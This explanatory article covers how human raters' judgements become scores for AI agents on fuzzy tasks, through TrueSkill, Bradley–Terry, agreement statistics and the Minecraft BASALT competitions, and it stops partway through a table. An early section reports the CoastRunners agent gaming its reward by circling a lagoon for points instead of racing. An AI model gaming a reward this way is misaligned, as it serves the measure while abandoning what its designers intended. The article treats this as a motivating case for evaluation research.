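# Human judgement as the measure of AI agents on tasks that are hard to specify

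## How human judgements become scores

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as steering a character through a video game or changing the code of an application. For many goals, such as winning a game of chess, a few lines of code can check whether the agent succeeded. In a hard-to-specify task, also called a fuzzy task, people can judge success but nobody can fully express it as a program. For example, people can tell whether a house fits the style of the surrounding village without being able to write down everything that style requires. To find out how well agents do on such tasks, researchers use raters, people who watch the agent's behaviour or inspect the finished product and judge it.

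Turning raters' answers into a score requires deciding what to ask and in what form, choosing a statistical model that combines the answers into one number per agent, and checking whether other raters would have answered the same way. Each of these choices affects what the final number means.

### Tasks without a usable reward function

Agents often learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. This requires a reward function, a program that assigns a number to what the agent does, and training favours behaviour that earns higher numbers. To write this function precisely, a designer must list in advance every outcome and constraint that matters. In *BEDD*, a collection of demonstrations and human judgements from the block-building game Minecraft, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) observe that the resulting rewards often fall short of what the designer intended.

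The usual example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

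DeepMind (2020) classed the points as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward for reaching a better position and loses the same amount on leaving it, so a closed loop adds nothing to its total. The targets in the lagoon were not potential-based, because the agent gained points from them on every lap.

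The boat race can be fixed by rewarding the boat that crosses the line first, which a program can detect. The agent would then have no incentive to stay in the lagoon. A house in the village style is harder to reward, because there is no correct formula to replace a faulty one. A designer could reward walls, a roof, a door and the right share of local materials, and an agent could still satisfy the whole list with something that nobody would call a house. The designer would also have to start again for a desert village, where the houses are sandstone.

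Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward functions are wrongly treated in training as the single source of truth about correct behaviour in every situation, when they are only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designers want. Their competition, BASALT, therefore described each of four Minecraft tasks in a paragraph of English and provided no reward function. They accepted human evaluation as unavoidable for such tasks, since any other measure would probably need a specification that nobody can write. Automated judges, models that score an agent in place of a human rater, have since weakened that argument somewhat, but people still have to check whether those models judge well.

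### What raters answer, and in what form

A quantitative criterion concerns a concrete achievement, such as whether the agent found a cave, and a rater can answer it with yes, no or a count. A qualitative criterion concerns manner, quality or fit, such as whether a new house matches its neighbours. Milani and colleagues collected judgements on both.

Criteria that leave little to argue about can still need a person to check them. For example, somebody has to watch the video to tell a natural cave from a hole that the agent dug. Many tasks combine such criteria with more debatable ones. BASALT's waterfall task required a waterfall and a scenic picture of it, so raters had to consider both whether there was a waterfall and how pleasing the picture looked. An overall judgement, a single verdict on who did better or how well one agent did, leaves each rater to decide how much each criterion matters.

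The form of the judge's answer is a separate choice. Yes-or-no answers are quick to give and simple to count. They also have an absolute meaning, so a result such as "found a cave in seven attempts out of ten" stays true whichever other agents took part. But they don't record how badly an agent failed or how well it succeeded. An agent that builds a house with four good walls and no roof gets the same zero as one that builds nothing. If every agent fails, or every agent succeeds, the answers don't distinguish between them.

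Absolute ratings, such as marks from 1 to 5, record degrees of success and measure each agent against the task rather than against other agents, but they are hard to calibrate. Milani and colleagues ask how a rater should score an agent that only partly completes a task, and how to keep that score consistent with other agents' scores. Two raters may give the same attempt different marks, and a rater who has just watched five hopeless attempts may score the sixth too generously. Written descriptions or sample videos for each mark help. Anyone who averages these marks also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which is seldom tested.

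A pairwise comparison avoids much of this. The rater sees two agents attempt the same task and picks the better one, often with a draw allowed. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer because neither has to place the attempts on a scale. But the result doesn't show how good either attempt was, so an agent can win even if both failed. It also doesn't show the margin, since a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The number of pairs grows quickly too, with 20 agents forming 190 pairs on a single task, even without repeat comparisons. In practice raters see only some of the pairs, so researchers need a way to score all the agents from an incomplete set of results.

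### The Bradley–Terry model

The share of comparisons that an agent wins is a poor score if some agents happened to meet weaker opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the opposition by giving each agent a strength $\gamma$, a positive number. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out, the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ is

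$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}, \qquad u_i = \log \gamma_i .$$

An agent of strength 3 should win three quarters of its matches against an agent of strength 1, and a third of its matches against one of strength 6. Researchers start with the wins and losses, and use a computer to search for the strengths that would make those results most probable under the formula.

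If agent A usually beats agent B and B usually beats agent C, the model predicts how A would do against C even if no rater compared them. This works only if a chain of comparisons links all the agents. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, their answers don't show whether A is better than C.

Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all 45 pairwise win probabilities among ten agents with only nine free numbers. That works only if the agents fall into a single order. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as an example where it fails. Judgements of houses could also go in a circle. Raters might prefer A to B for its style, B to C because it is finished, and C to A because the builder left the village intact. No set of strengths can reproduce such a circle, and the fitted scores would not show it.

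The original formula does not account for draws, so anyone using it must also decide how to count them. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, counts each decisive vote as two matches with the same result and each draw as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). The alternative is to discard draws, which also discards evidence that the two models are close.

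Huang and colleagues also tested how robust such rankings are. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003 per cent of the human votes was enough to change which model came first, so the leader's margin was slim. They deliberately removed the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would usually have far less effect. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert raters and carefully written questions, were notably more robust.

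### TrueSkill, step by step

In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present a rating system they developed at Microsoft to match players of similar ability on the Xbox Live gaming service. Researchers also use it to evaluate agents, treating each comparison by a rater as one match. The system resembles Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The larger differences are that TrueSkill attaches an uncertainty to every score and revises the scores after each match.

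For each agent, the system stores a bell curve of plausible skill levels, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. On the Xbox scale, every newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33, which makes the curve wide because little is known yet about the newcomer's skill.

An agent's performance in a match equals its skill plus random noise with standard deviation $\beta$, which Herbrich and colleagues set to half the starting deviation, or 4.17. The better performance wins, so a weaker agent sometimes beats a stronger one. If raters may declare a draw, a match counts as a draw unless the two performances differ by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. The organisers calculate this margin from the share of draws they expect. On this scale, an expected share of 10 per cent gives a margin of about 0.74.

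After the match, both curves change. For a win without draws, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the winner's formulas, and *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (2014) includes the loser's as well. With $W$ for the winner and $L$ for the loser, the calculation begins with

$$c = \sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_W^2 + \sigma_L^2}, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_W - \mu_L}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v\,(v + t),$$

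where $\phi(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $t$ and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$. The quantity $c$ combines all the sources of uncertainty about the match, and $t$ is the winner's prior lead measured in units of $c$. The means then move apart or together:

$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v .$$

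For each agent the variance shrinks:

$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,w\right).$$

The factor $v$ grows with how surprising the result is, from close to zero when a clear favourite wins to large when an outsider does. The factor $\sigma^2/c$ makes the scores of agents with a short record move further than those of agents with a long one.

Suppose two new agents both start at mean 25 and deviation 8.33, with noise of 4.17 and no draws. The squared deviations are 69.4 each and the squared noise is 17.4, so $c = \sqrt{34.7 + 138.9} = 13.18$. The means are equal, so $t$ is zero. With $t$ at zero, $\phi$ is 0.399 and $\Phi$ is 0.5, so $v$ is 0.798 and $w$ is its square, 0.637. Each mean moves by $69.4/13.18 \times 0.798$, or 4.2 points, which puts the winner at 29.2 and the loser at 20.8. Both variances fall by about a quarter, from 69.4 to 51.8, so both deviations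 drop to 7.19.

With these new values, the winner has a 76 per cent chance of winning a rematch. If it wins again, each mean moves by only 1.8 points, because the result was likely. If it loses, each mean moves by 5.7 points, which puts the first loser ahead at 26.5 to 23.5, although each agent has won once. An exact calculation would leave them level. TrueSkill doesn't because, after every match, it keeps a separate bell curve for each agent and discards the connection between their skills that the match created. The order of the matches therefore affects the scores, though less so as results accumulate, the deviations shrink and the updates get smaller. This is one more reason to distrust a TrueSkill ranking built on few comparisons.

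Herbrich and colleagues also let the system add a small amount of variance between matches, because human players improve or get rusty. A finished agent on a recorded video does neither, so the worked example omits this variance. Xbox Live leaderboards displayed $\mu - 3\sigma$, a deliberately cautious figure that is 0 for a newcomer and 7.6 for the agent that has just won its first match.

Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the older rating system from chess, because Elo does not estimate uncertainty and because TrueSkill can handle matches among more than two agents. The first reason matters more for BASALT, since its raters saw agents only in pairs.

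### Scores depend on the pool

Both models use only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every agent's score would not change any forecast. Chatbot Arena therefore fixes Mixtral 8x7B Instruct at 1,114 points and scores the other language models relative to it, as Huang and colleagues report. TrueSkill's starting mean of 25 is a similar convention.

A score of 29.2 doesn't show that an agent can do the task. The two agents in the worked example would get the same scores whether both built excellent houses or both failed, as long as the judgement between them was the same. Scores from different competitions can be compared only if some of the same agents took part in both. Organisers can add human players and a randomly acting agent to the pool as reference points, as Milani and colleagues did. The scores then show whether an agent is nearer to the humans or to the random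 agent, but judges still need to answer a separate yes-or-no question about whether it finished the house.

### Measuring agreement between raters

In a video game, the noise term $\beta$ describes how much a player's performance varies from game to game. When raters compare videos, it also includes differences between the raters. In the data, a disagreement between two raters about the same pair of videos looks the same as an agent doing well once and badly the next time. To find out how much the raters differ, researchers have to give several of them the same material and measure their agreement directly.

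Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Anyone can understand it, and it can flatter the raters badly, because people who answer without looking will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each answer,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

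A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, 0 means they agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Suppose that two raters watch 100 episodes, each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 84. If they assigned their passes at random, they would both pass an episode with probability $0.9 \times 0.9$ and both fail it with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, so chance alone gives 82 per cent agreement. The raters exceed that by 2 points out of a possible 18. If each rater instead passes 50 episodes and they still agree on 84, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and they exceed it by 34 points out of a possible 50.

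| | Each rater passes 90 | Each rater passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
| Raters differ | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The counts suggest that the low kappa reflects a real weakness in the ratings. Some statisticians instead regard it as a defect of the coefficient, since the raters agreed on 84 episodes and kappa is low only because failures are rare. But in the first case each rater failed ten episodes, and only two of these were the same, when chance would have produced one. The ratings therefore give very little information about which episodes failed, though they may be adequate for someone who needs only the overall pass rate, which both raters put at 90 per cent. Without the underlying counts, a reader cannot tell from kappa which situation applies, and the verbal labels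 that papers often attach to it, such as "moderate" or "substantial", are conventions that do not help.

The basic form of kappa suits two raters who both answer every item from a list of unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha covers more untidy data, with any number of raters, gaps where somebody skipped an item, and ordered scales. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

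Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For pass and fail, two answers are either the same or different, and alpha is almost equal to kappa in the examples above, at 0.12 and 0.68. For marks out of five, the distance can be the squared difference, which is 1 between a 4 and a 5 and 16 between a 1 and a 5. Basic kappa would count both as equal disagreements.

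The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in the marks that comes from real differences between the things rated:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{residual variance}}.$$

Several versions exist, and they can give quite different results for the same data. If one rater gives three houses marks of 2, 3 and 4, and a milder rater gives them 3, 4 and 5, they agree perfectly on the order and spacing. A version that measures consistency ignores the constant gap between the raters and yields 1. A version that measures absolute agreement includes the variance between raters, as in the formula above, and yields 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking the houses, but absolute agreement matters if a house needs a 4 to pass.

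The coefficient also depends on whether it describes one rater or the average of several. If a single rater has a coefficient of 0.40, the average of five such raters has one of about 0.77, because their separate errors partly cancel. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who mistakes the second for the first will greatly overestimate the reliability of a single rater.

### Reliability and validity

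All four statistics measure reliability, the degree to which repeated judgements give the same result, whether from the same rater or different ones. Validity is the degree to which a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. The points in the boat race were perfectly reliable, since the same run through the lagoon would earn the same total every time, but they had no validity as a measure of racing.

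Raters can agree with each other and still judge the wrong thing. If everyone who compares two village houses picks the bigger one, kappa will be close to 1, even though the task asked about style. More raters would not help, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but preserves an error that everybody shares. TrueSkill's deviation does not reveal a shared error either, since it falls with each new result whether or not the raters are answering the right question.

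Low reliability limits validity, since a rater who answers at random cannot be tracking anything. This limit applies less to the average of many judgements than to a single one, as the rise from 0.40 to 0.77 shows. Not every disagreement is an error, because raters may differ in taste or weigh the same faults differently.

When they planned BASALT, Shah and colleagues treated the reproducibility of scores and the bias of raters as separate concerns. They expected a second group of raters to produce similar and consistent results, though not exactly the same scores. They also recognised that raters might overlook something important or give too much weight to something trivial. They did not think this a major problem for the competition, because teams were supposed to build agents that raters would prefer, regardless of what the organisers cared about. That is a fair rule for awarding a prize,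 but claiming that the winning agent can build in the style of a village requires evidence that the raters judged style.

Such evidence has to come from outside the agreement statistics. Milani and colleagues propose checking the scores of an agent that acts at random. It should do badly on every question except the one about which player harmed the village least. If it does well on any other question, something is wrong with the question or with the answers.

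## Ranking Minecraft agents from paired videos in the BASALT competitions

The BASALT competitions ran in 2021 and 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted agents for four Minecraft tasks, and raters compared recordings of those agents in pairs. The organisers used the comparisons to rank the agents and awarded prizes based on the ranking. They also published the instructions, the scores and, for 2022, the raters' answers, so outsiders can check how much each step affected the result.

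### The four tasks

Minecraft players move through a landscape of blocks, which they can dig up, carry and stack. The tasks were the same in both years, apart from small details. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a retrospective on the second competition, reproduces the instructions that teams received. The human times below are averages from the recordings of human players that Milani and colleagues published in *BEDD*.

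| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Starting on a plain, look around for a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 min | 1 min |
| Waterfall | In the mountains, build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 min | 1.4 min |
| Animal pen | Next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and at least two animals of a single kind, without harming the village | 5 min | 2 min |
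| House | Build a new house in the style of the village, in a suitable place, without harming the village, then give a short tour of it | 12 min | 6.5 min |

The organisers told teams that they were more interested in slight variations on a neighbouring house, in the same style, than in an exact copy. This makes the house task especially hard to check with a program.

Minecraft has no camera, so the last moment of the recording counts as the picture of the waterfall. In 2021 an agent ended the recording by throwing a snowball, and in 2022 by pressing the Escape key. The 2022 rating form still described the snowball, although the list of starting items no longer included one. A rater who took the form literally could have concluded that no agent had taken a picture. The mismatch probably had little effect on the ranking, since it applied to every agent, but it shows how easily raters and teams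 can end up with different versions of a task.

### From a submitted agent to a match

The organisers ran each agent in a fixed set of worlds. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same starting point and surroundings. The 2022 competition used ten seeds for each task. Both videos in a match came from the same seed, so an agent could not win just because it started closer to a cave than its opponent.

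The rater watched the two videos and chose the left player, the right player or a draw. TrueSkill used these answers to update each agent's score, and the uncertainty in that score, after every match. It scored agents separately on each task, because an agent that navigates well may be unable to build anything.

In 2022 the system chose each pair of videos to reduce the uncertainty in the current scores as much as possible. This saved money, because repeatedly comparing an expert player with a randomly acting agent adds little information. It also led raters to spend much of their time on close matches.

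Using only ten seeds limits how well the scores measure an agent's general ability. The pool contained 17 agents, so there were 170 videos per task if the organisers recorded one attempt per seed. Raters made 722 comparisons on the cave task, so they watched each cave video eight or nine times on average. More comparisons would have reduced TrueSkill's uncertainty about how these videos compare, but would not have shown how the agents would do in other worlds. TrueSkill's reported uncertainty therefore probably understates the uncertainty about how good an agent is in general.

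### Combining four tasks into one score

A team's final score had to combine its results on all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they first converted each TrueSkill score $x$ into

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

and then averaged the four results. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' scores on that task. They are separate from the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that TrueSkill keeps for each agent.

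The original plan, in Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, was to divide by $\sigma$ alone, so that a task with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others. But if all the agents behave almost identically on a task, $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies meaningless differences. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

The house task in 2021 shows why they needed this floor. No team made much progress on it, and the scores of the eleven entries had a standard deviation of only about 0.09 TrueSkill points. The uncertainty in each agent's score on a task was typically about 0.7 points, so the differences between the houses were almost certainly noise. Without the floor, the formula would have multiplied those differences by more than ten. The last column below gives averages recalculated from the published scores, with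 each task's scores divided by their own standard deviation.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Published average | Average without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

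Without the floor, KAIROS would have dropped from first place to fourth and mina would have won a prize, largely because of a 0.18-point lead on a task that no agent could do.

However, the floor also applied to the cave and pen tasks, where the standard deviations were about 0.5 and 0.7, so these tasks counted for less than the waterfall task, where it was about 1. KAIROS won entirely because of its waterfall score, since its other three scores add up to slightly less than zero, while obsidian was above average on all four tasks. Shah and colleagues wanted normalisation to stop any one task from unduly driving the final scores, but one task did drive the winning team's score. A floor of 0.7 would have been just as easy to defend, so the order of the top teams depended partly on the choice of floor as well as on the raters' judgements.

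### The 2021 ranking and its public leaderboard

In 2021 the organisers paid a small group of contractors, eight of whom they thank by name, to make the comparisons that decided the prizes. The contractors continued until the ranking was reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons.

The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, a gap of 0.12 between first and third. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 on each task gives about 0.35 for a team's average and about 0.5 for the difference between two teams. Shah and colleagues accept that a rerun could plausibly put the three teams in a different order, though they considered the gap between these teams and the rest to be large. But NotYourRL, in third place, was only 0.50 ahead of mina, which is no more than the uncertainty in this rough calculation, so a rerun could conceivably have changed who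 won the third prize too.

While developing their agents, teams could follow a public leaderboard on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition. Visitors to the site and competitors supplied the comparisons, and each comparison counted as an entry in a $500 lottery. The plan was for paid contractors who were not competing to judge the top 50 agents from this stage, to reduce the risk of sabotage and noise.

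The final ranking was completely different from the public one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to too few comparisons on the public leaderboard. That is probably part of the explanation, but the raters had also changed, and some of the public raters had an interest in seeing other teams do badly. The inaccurate leaderboard hurt the teams because they had no reward function for checking whether a change had improved their agent. The organisers recommended that future competitions either make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it.

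For 2022 the organisers replaced the public votes with their own quick assessment. According to the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, an organiser would watch one recording of the agent on each task and give it a mark from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a random agent, 2 the organisers' baseline, and 5 human level. The marks gave teams a rough idea of where they stood and had no effect on the final ranking. This method avoids voters with a stake in the result and takes little work, but a mark based on one recording depends heavily on the luck of a single attempt.

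Human evaluation was also slow. In 2021 the organisers announced the winners only about a week before the workshop, and they advised their successors to allow three months between the submission deadline and the workshop. The abstract of NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* indicates that the organisers had only preliminary results to present in December 2022. They kept collecting comparisons into January 2023.

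### Recruiting and filtering crowd workers in 2022

The second competition recruited its raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs. Applicants needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of 99 per cent or more. They also had to pass a short multiple-choice test about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. To pass, they had to tick at least 65 per cent of the boxes correctly.

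After each comparison, raters had to explain their overall judgement in at least 100 characters. The organisers checked these explanations by hand for signs of carelessness, such as duplicated or irrelevant text. They removed 417 answers, 12 per cent of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues found that the explanations helped substantially and recommend them for other competitions with human raters. The method would be less effective now, because a careless worker can have a language model write a relevant explanation in seconds.

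The work was spread unevenly over many people. The most active worker supplied only about 10 per cent of the answers. Around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so together they supplied at least a third of the data.

These checks test whether a worker knows the game and makes an effort. They don't test whether the worker's judgements are valid, since a conscientious rater who always prefers the bigger house would pass them all.

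The organisers paid 3.75 dollars per answer because they expected each one to take 15 minutes. Milani and colleagues report in *BEDD* that workers took about five minutes on average, which raised the effective pay from 15 to almost 44 dollars an hour. Collecting the data cost 14,849.16 dollars in total, or about 4.87 dollars for each answer that passed the filter and roughly 870 dollars for each of the 17 agents in the pool. The proposal for the first competition had estimated about 100 dollars per submission.

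The short time that raters spent comparing houses is a little worrying. A single attempt could last 12 minutes, yet the average comparison of two attempts took just over six, including the questions and the written explanation. This doesn't prove that anyone was careless, since agents may have ended their attempts early and a rater can watch both videos at once. But a fixed payment per answer rewards speed, and a rater who skips through a video can easily miss an agent knocking a hole in a neighbour's wall.

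### How far the agents were from human players

Alongside the teams' agents, the 2022 pool included a random agent and two human players. Both humans were experts from the organising team, so "human level" here means the level of someone who knows Minecraft and the tasks very well. GoUp and UniTeam were the two highest-ranked teams. The organisers had trained the baseline agent to imitate recordings of human players.

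| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | Baseline | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

(The text of the retrospective gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which matches neither the average in its own table nor the sum of the four task scores, 2.91.)

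GoUp clearly beat the other teams but scored 1.44 points below the weaker human. It came closest on the waterfall and was furthest behind on the animal pen. The sponsors had offered an additional 100,000 dollars for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* defined this as raters preferring the agent's attempt to a human's at least half the time. The announcement did not specify how draws would count, which could have mattered in a closer contest, but no agent came near the humans on any task except perhaps the waterfall.

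GoUp's 0.73 is not comparable with the 0.67 that won in 2021, so the small difference doesn't show how much the agents improved. The 2021 table contains only the teams and the baseline. In 2022 the teams' scores average below zero on every task, which suggests that the organisers included the two human players when they calculated the mean and standard deviation. The humans were far above everyone else, so including them would raise both figures, which lowers the teams' scores and brings them closer together. A team could have improved a lot and still received a lower score.

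The ranking also doesn't reflect how an agent achieved its result. The organisers wanted to encourage methods that learn from human feedback. GoUp trained image-recognition models to find things like animals and flat ground, but built its houses with hard-coded sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors. This was within the rules, and raters who see only a video have no reason to mark it down. The organisers therefore had their advisers award separate research prizes after reading how each agent worked as well as watching it. Two of the five advisers chose KABasalt, which had averaged −0.38, slightly below the baseline. Another chose KAIROS, the previous year's winner, which had finished at −0.36 with a more ambitious learning method.

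### What a draw can mean

Raters declared far fewer draws in the second competition. Milani and colleagues put the 2021 rate at 80 per cent, without a breakdown by task. For 2022 they give these figures:

| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 201 | 27.84% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 210 | 30.79% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44.20% |
| House | 731 | 320 | 43.78% |
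| All four | 3,049 | 1,135 | 37.23% |

They take the decline in the draw rate as evidence that their evaluation method is useful, though they add that the move from contractors to crowd workers may explain it. They are right to be cautious, because too much changed between the two years for the decline to show that the method is useful.

One difference between the two years was the agents. In 2022, teams could start from OpenAI's VPT, a model that had learned to play Minecraft from a large collection of videos, and all the agents could move around the game world. In 2021, even the best agents found caves much less often than people did, and hardly any agent made progress on the house. When two agents both achieve nothing, "draw" is the sensible answer, so a high draw rate in that case reflects weak agents rather than a weak method.

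The pool had also changed. The 2021 leaderboard lists no humans or random agent, while the 2022 pool had two humans and one random agent. About a third of all possible pairs in 2022 involved at least one of these three, and most of those matches are easy to decide. How often they came up depended on how the system chose the pairs. Evenly balanced matches are the most likely to end in a draw, and the documentation of the TrueSkill software package equates the quality of a match with the probability of a draw. A different selection of matches between the same agents would therefore have produced a different draw rate.

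Requiring a written explanation may also have discouraged draws. A rater who wants to finish quickly can click "draw" without watching closely, but having to write 100 characters about it makes this less attractive. The filter then removed some of the remaining careless answers, but it can't account for much of the decline. Even if all 417 removed answers had been draws, restoring them would raise the 2022 draw rate only to about 45 per cent.

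The differences between tasks within 2022 are better evidence, because the raters, the form and the pool of agents were the same throughout. Raters declared more draws on the pen and the house, where Milani and colleagues collected extra answers to make the ranking more stable. They conclude that the agents were harder to tell apart on these tasks. The scores fit this explanation. In the published table, the ten teams other than GoUp span about half a point on the pen and the house, compared with more than a full point on the cave and the waterfall. However, TrueSkill moves two agents' scores closer together when they draw, so the narrower span isn't independent confirmation.

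Fewer draws do not mean better judgements. If every rater chose left or right by tossing a coin, there would be no draws, but the ranking would be worthless. To establish that the additional decisive answers carry information, the organisers would need to show that different raters make the same choice when they see the same two videos. The competition was poorly suited to testing this because there was little systematic repetition. With 17 agents and ten seeds, each task had 1,360 possible matches, and even the pen task received only 914 comparisons.

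A draw can mean that both agents succeeded equally well or that both failed completely. It can also mean that the rater had no clear preference, perhaps because one house looked better while the other builder did less damage, or because the rater had stopped paying attention. TrueSkill treats all these draws the same. Draws from inattentive raters do the most harm because they narrow the gap between strong and weak agents' ratings for no reason.

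A clear preference for one agent can also leave it uncertain whether either succeeded. *BEDD* includes a rater's explanation of a waterfall match in which neither agent completed the task. The rater preferred the agent on the right because it could at least move around, while the other could not get up the side of a mountain.

Milani and colleagues published the 3,049 answers along with each rater's yes-or-no answers about concrete achievements, such as whether each player had created a waterfall. Readers can use the yes-or-no answers to distinguish most of the draws between two successful agents from draws between two that failed, although an inattentive rater's draw may still look like either.

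## Quantitative and qualitative questions in the BASALT questionnaire

The overall judgement decided the 2022 ranking, but raters also answered six to ten specific questions about each pair of videos. Milani and colleagues published these answers in December 2023 as part of the BEDD dataset. Readers can use them to check, for example, whether an agent that did well on the waterfall task made better waterfalls or just made them more often.

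### The questions, task by task

Raters watched the two videos side by side and then filled in a form. They first answered "direct questions" for each player separately, then comparative questions, where they chose the left player, the right player, a draw or "N/A". Finally, they gave an overall judgement and a written explanation. In an appendix, Milani and colleagues call the direct questions quantitative and the comparative ones qualitative.

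| Task | Quantitative questions | Qualitative questions | Comparisons | Answers, including the overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 1 | 7 | 722 | 6,498 |
| Waterfall | 2 | 4 | 682 | 4,774 |
| Animal pen | 6 | 4 | 914 | 10,054 |
| House | 1 | 7 | 731 | 6,579 |
| All four | 10 | 22 | 3,049 | 27,905 |

The total in the last column matches the 27,905 "comparison points" that Milani and colleagues report as the dataset's size, so their figure counts every question on every form as answered. The figure also makes the dataset sound larger than it is, because nine answers from one rater about the same two videos are much weaker evidence than nine answers from different raters.

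On the cave task, the only quantitative question was whether the player found and entered a cave. For the comparative questions, raters judged which player found a cave faster, moved more efficiently and searched unexplored areas better. They also compared how well the players chose promising areas, noticed caves that came into view and recognised that they had found one. Every form included a question about which player seemed more human-like.

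The waterfall form has two yes-or-no questions, on whether the player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with a view of it. Raters then compared the players' movement, the location of the waterfalls and the quality of the pictures.

For the animal pen, raters answered yes or no to whether the player harmed the village, built an enclosure that animals could not escape from, and put at least two animals of the same type in it. They also checked that it held only one type of animal, had a gate and stood next to a house. The comparative questions concern the location, the search for animals and the skill with which the player penned them. (One passage in the appendix gives this task four quantitative questions, but the full list has six.)

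The house form has one yes-or-no question, about harm to the village. For the other questions, raters compared the players on location, how much each structure resembled a house, how well each player avoided leaving unnecessary blocks, and use of the right blocks. They also compared how well each house matched the village's style and how good it looked.

The six yes-or-no questions about the pen cover nearly everything in the task description, so the answers show whether an agent completed the task. The house form has no question about whether the player built a house, only about which structure seemed more like one, and it omits the tour that players had to give at the end. A reader would need the raters' explanations to work out how often the agents built a house, or which draws were between two failures.

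### The form of a question and its content

The labels "quantitative" and "qualitative" suggest a difference in subject matter, but in practice they follow the form of the answer. Every question about each player separately counts as quantitative, and every comparison counts as qualitative. Sorting some of the questions by form and content separately gives a different picture:

| | Mostly a matter of fact | Needs interpretation |
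|---|---|---|
| **Each player separately** | Did the player find and enter a cave? Does the pen have a gate? | Did the player harm the village? |
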